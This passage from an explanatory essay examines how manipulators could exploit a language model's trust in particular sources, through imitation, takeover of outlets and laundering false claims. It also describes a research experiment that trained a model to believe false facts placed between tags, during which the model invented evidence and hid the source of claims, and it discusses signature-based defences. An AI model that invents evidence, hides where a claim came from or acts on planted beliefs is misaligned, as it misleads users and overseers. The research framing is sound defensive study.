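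None of these groups is independent enough to be the only judge. Publishing the reasons for ratings and allowing appeals seem more important than which group does the rating, since they make unfair ratings easier to discover. Khan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust or override a model's source preferences. This would limit the power of any central rater, but some users would choose only sources that agree with them.

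### What a trusted name is worth to a manipulator

Training a source preference makes some attacks harder and others more rewarding. In the earlier example, each forum's claim had odds of 1.5 to 1 and the reference work's had 9 to 1. If all the sources are independent, it takes six forums to outweigh the reference work, because 1.5⁶ is more than 9. If training leads the model to treat the reference work as 99% reliable, the odds become 99 to 1 and it takes 12 forums.

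Someone running fake forums now needs twice the effort, but a single page that passes as the reference work has the influence of nearly 12 forums instead of nearly six. If the model also learns to ignore copies, no number of identical pages will be enough, and the manipulator has a strong reason to target the trusted source.

The easiest way to exploit a model's preference for a source is to imitate that source with a similar-looking name. Formatting text like a trusted kind of source can also help. In Sun and colleagues' test, misleading hints that looked like retrieved documents overturned 25.5% of GPT-5.5's correct answers, compared with 2.6% for forum replies and none for a user's stated belief. Each kind of hint came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap. SCOPE reduced the rate for retrieved documents from 52.0% to 24.7% in Qwen3-4B, but this was still more than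 twice the rate for forum replies.

A well-funded manipulator can take over a trusted source by buying it, hacking it or appointing its editor, and the source keeps its name, address and past record. If raters review each outlet once a year, the next review comes six months after a takeover on average, and the outlet can keep its rating for longer if it stays accurate on most subjects.

A manipulation campaign may be able to influence a trusted source without controlling it. It can send a misleading press release to a busy newsroom, or add a citation to Wikipedia, where links to the Pravda network have already appeared. If the trusted source then publishes the claim in its own words, copy detection would have little to find, and the model would give the claim more weight than it gave the original page.

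A manipulator can use the same preference to bury a true story. *Brand-as-Memory* warns that a model's reliance on news brands could help people launder content or suppress it. For example, a factory owner who learns that a leak is about to become public could have a friend publish the accurate details first on a site known for hoaxes. A model that had learned to dismiss the site might then treat later reports as repetitions of a hoax.

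### A channel that the model always believes

The experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* shows how far training can push trust in a labelled channel. Its purpose was to help safety researchers, who sometimes want a model to believe something false during a test, for example that nobody is testing it. Fine-tuning a new model for every false belief is slow, so Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tried to train one model to believe whatever appeared between a particular pair of tags:

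1. They generated false facts and, for each, hundreds of documents written as if it were true.
2. They placed each fact between the tags and put one of its documents after it. The model learned to predict the document but not the tagged fact.
3. They added documents about true facts, so that the tags didn't become a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations, so that the model would ignore irrelevant tags.
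4. They put new false facts between the tags and asked the model to use them.

One new fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one task was to plan a trip to Canada's capital that accounted for its altitude. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the tags or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model sometimes invented supporting evidence and dismissed the truth as outdated.

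These beliefs were weaker than those models acquire from ordinary training on documents about a single fact. The model was more likely to give them up when a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted them. It also often attributed tagged facts about recent events to the prompt, perhaps because it had no other knowledge of them. When Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to discourage this, the model did it less often. They caution that the training might have taught it to hide the source without believing the claim more deeply.

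The documents in this training always agreed with the tagged fact, so the model was never rewarded for rejecting it. A developer who wants a model to prefer reliable sources could create the same habit of acceptance by using a data set in which the approved source is always right. Including cases where better evidence shows that a usually reliable source is wrong might prevent this, much as SCOPE's balanced examples prevented blanket distrust. The training also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which removed information a reader would need to judge the claim. A source-preference reward should instead encourage the model to include that information.

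The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered. At the chosen rate, the model believed the false facts only when they appeared between the tags. At two and four times that rate, it also began to believe facts from its training when no tags were present. A model that learns to trust a channel can therefore keep believing what it learned there when the channel is absent. Sutradhar and Roger regard their method as a research tool and don't recommend it for deployed models.

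### What authentication would solve

Tags and publishers' names are ordinary text, so a web page can contain them without permission. To authenticate an article, a publisher can sign it with a secret key, which produces a signature that is hard to forge. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the article came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed a word. A developer could likewise delete its reserved tags from every page before the model reads it, so that only its own software can add them.

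This would stop most simple imitation. It would also catch a real article with one altered figure, which a model might otherwise accept because the rest is genuine. But a fake outlet with a name very like a famous one could get its own valid key, so the software has to look up which key belongs to which publisher instead of comparing names.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) moves some of the work of enforcing trust in sources outside the model. A fixed program ranks each input by its source and uses only the trusted inputs to decide what actions the system may take. Text from a less trusted source can contribute to an answer but cannot override a more trusted one. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text cannot determine the system's actions, but has only test results for how well the written answer resists manipulation. In tests with Gemma 4 26B, the defence worked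 94% of the time on new examples and 87% when attackers adapted to it. The system also raised the share of answers that attributed a fact to its less trusted source from 0% to 92%, so readers could discount the fact themselves.

A cryptographic signature shows who published a claim, but not whether it is true. A newspaper's new owner gets its signing keys. If a reporter believes a misleading press release, the newspaper will sign the false story too. State media can sign every article, including a flood report that is accurate but omits the deaths. The signature also covers only the exact text, so summaries and translations lose it, and so do copies in a corpus that stores only the words.

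A model trained to treat unsigned text as unreliable would also discount evidence from people who cannot sign it or cannot safely do so. A resident who photographs the broken flood wall may have no signing key, and may need to stay anonymous to avoid arrest.
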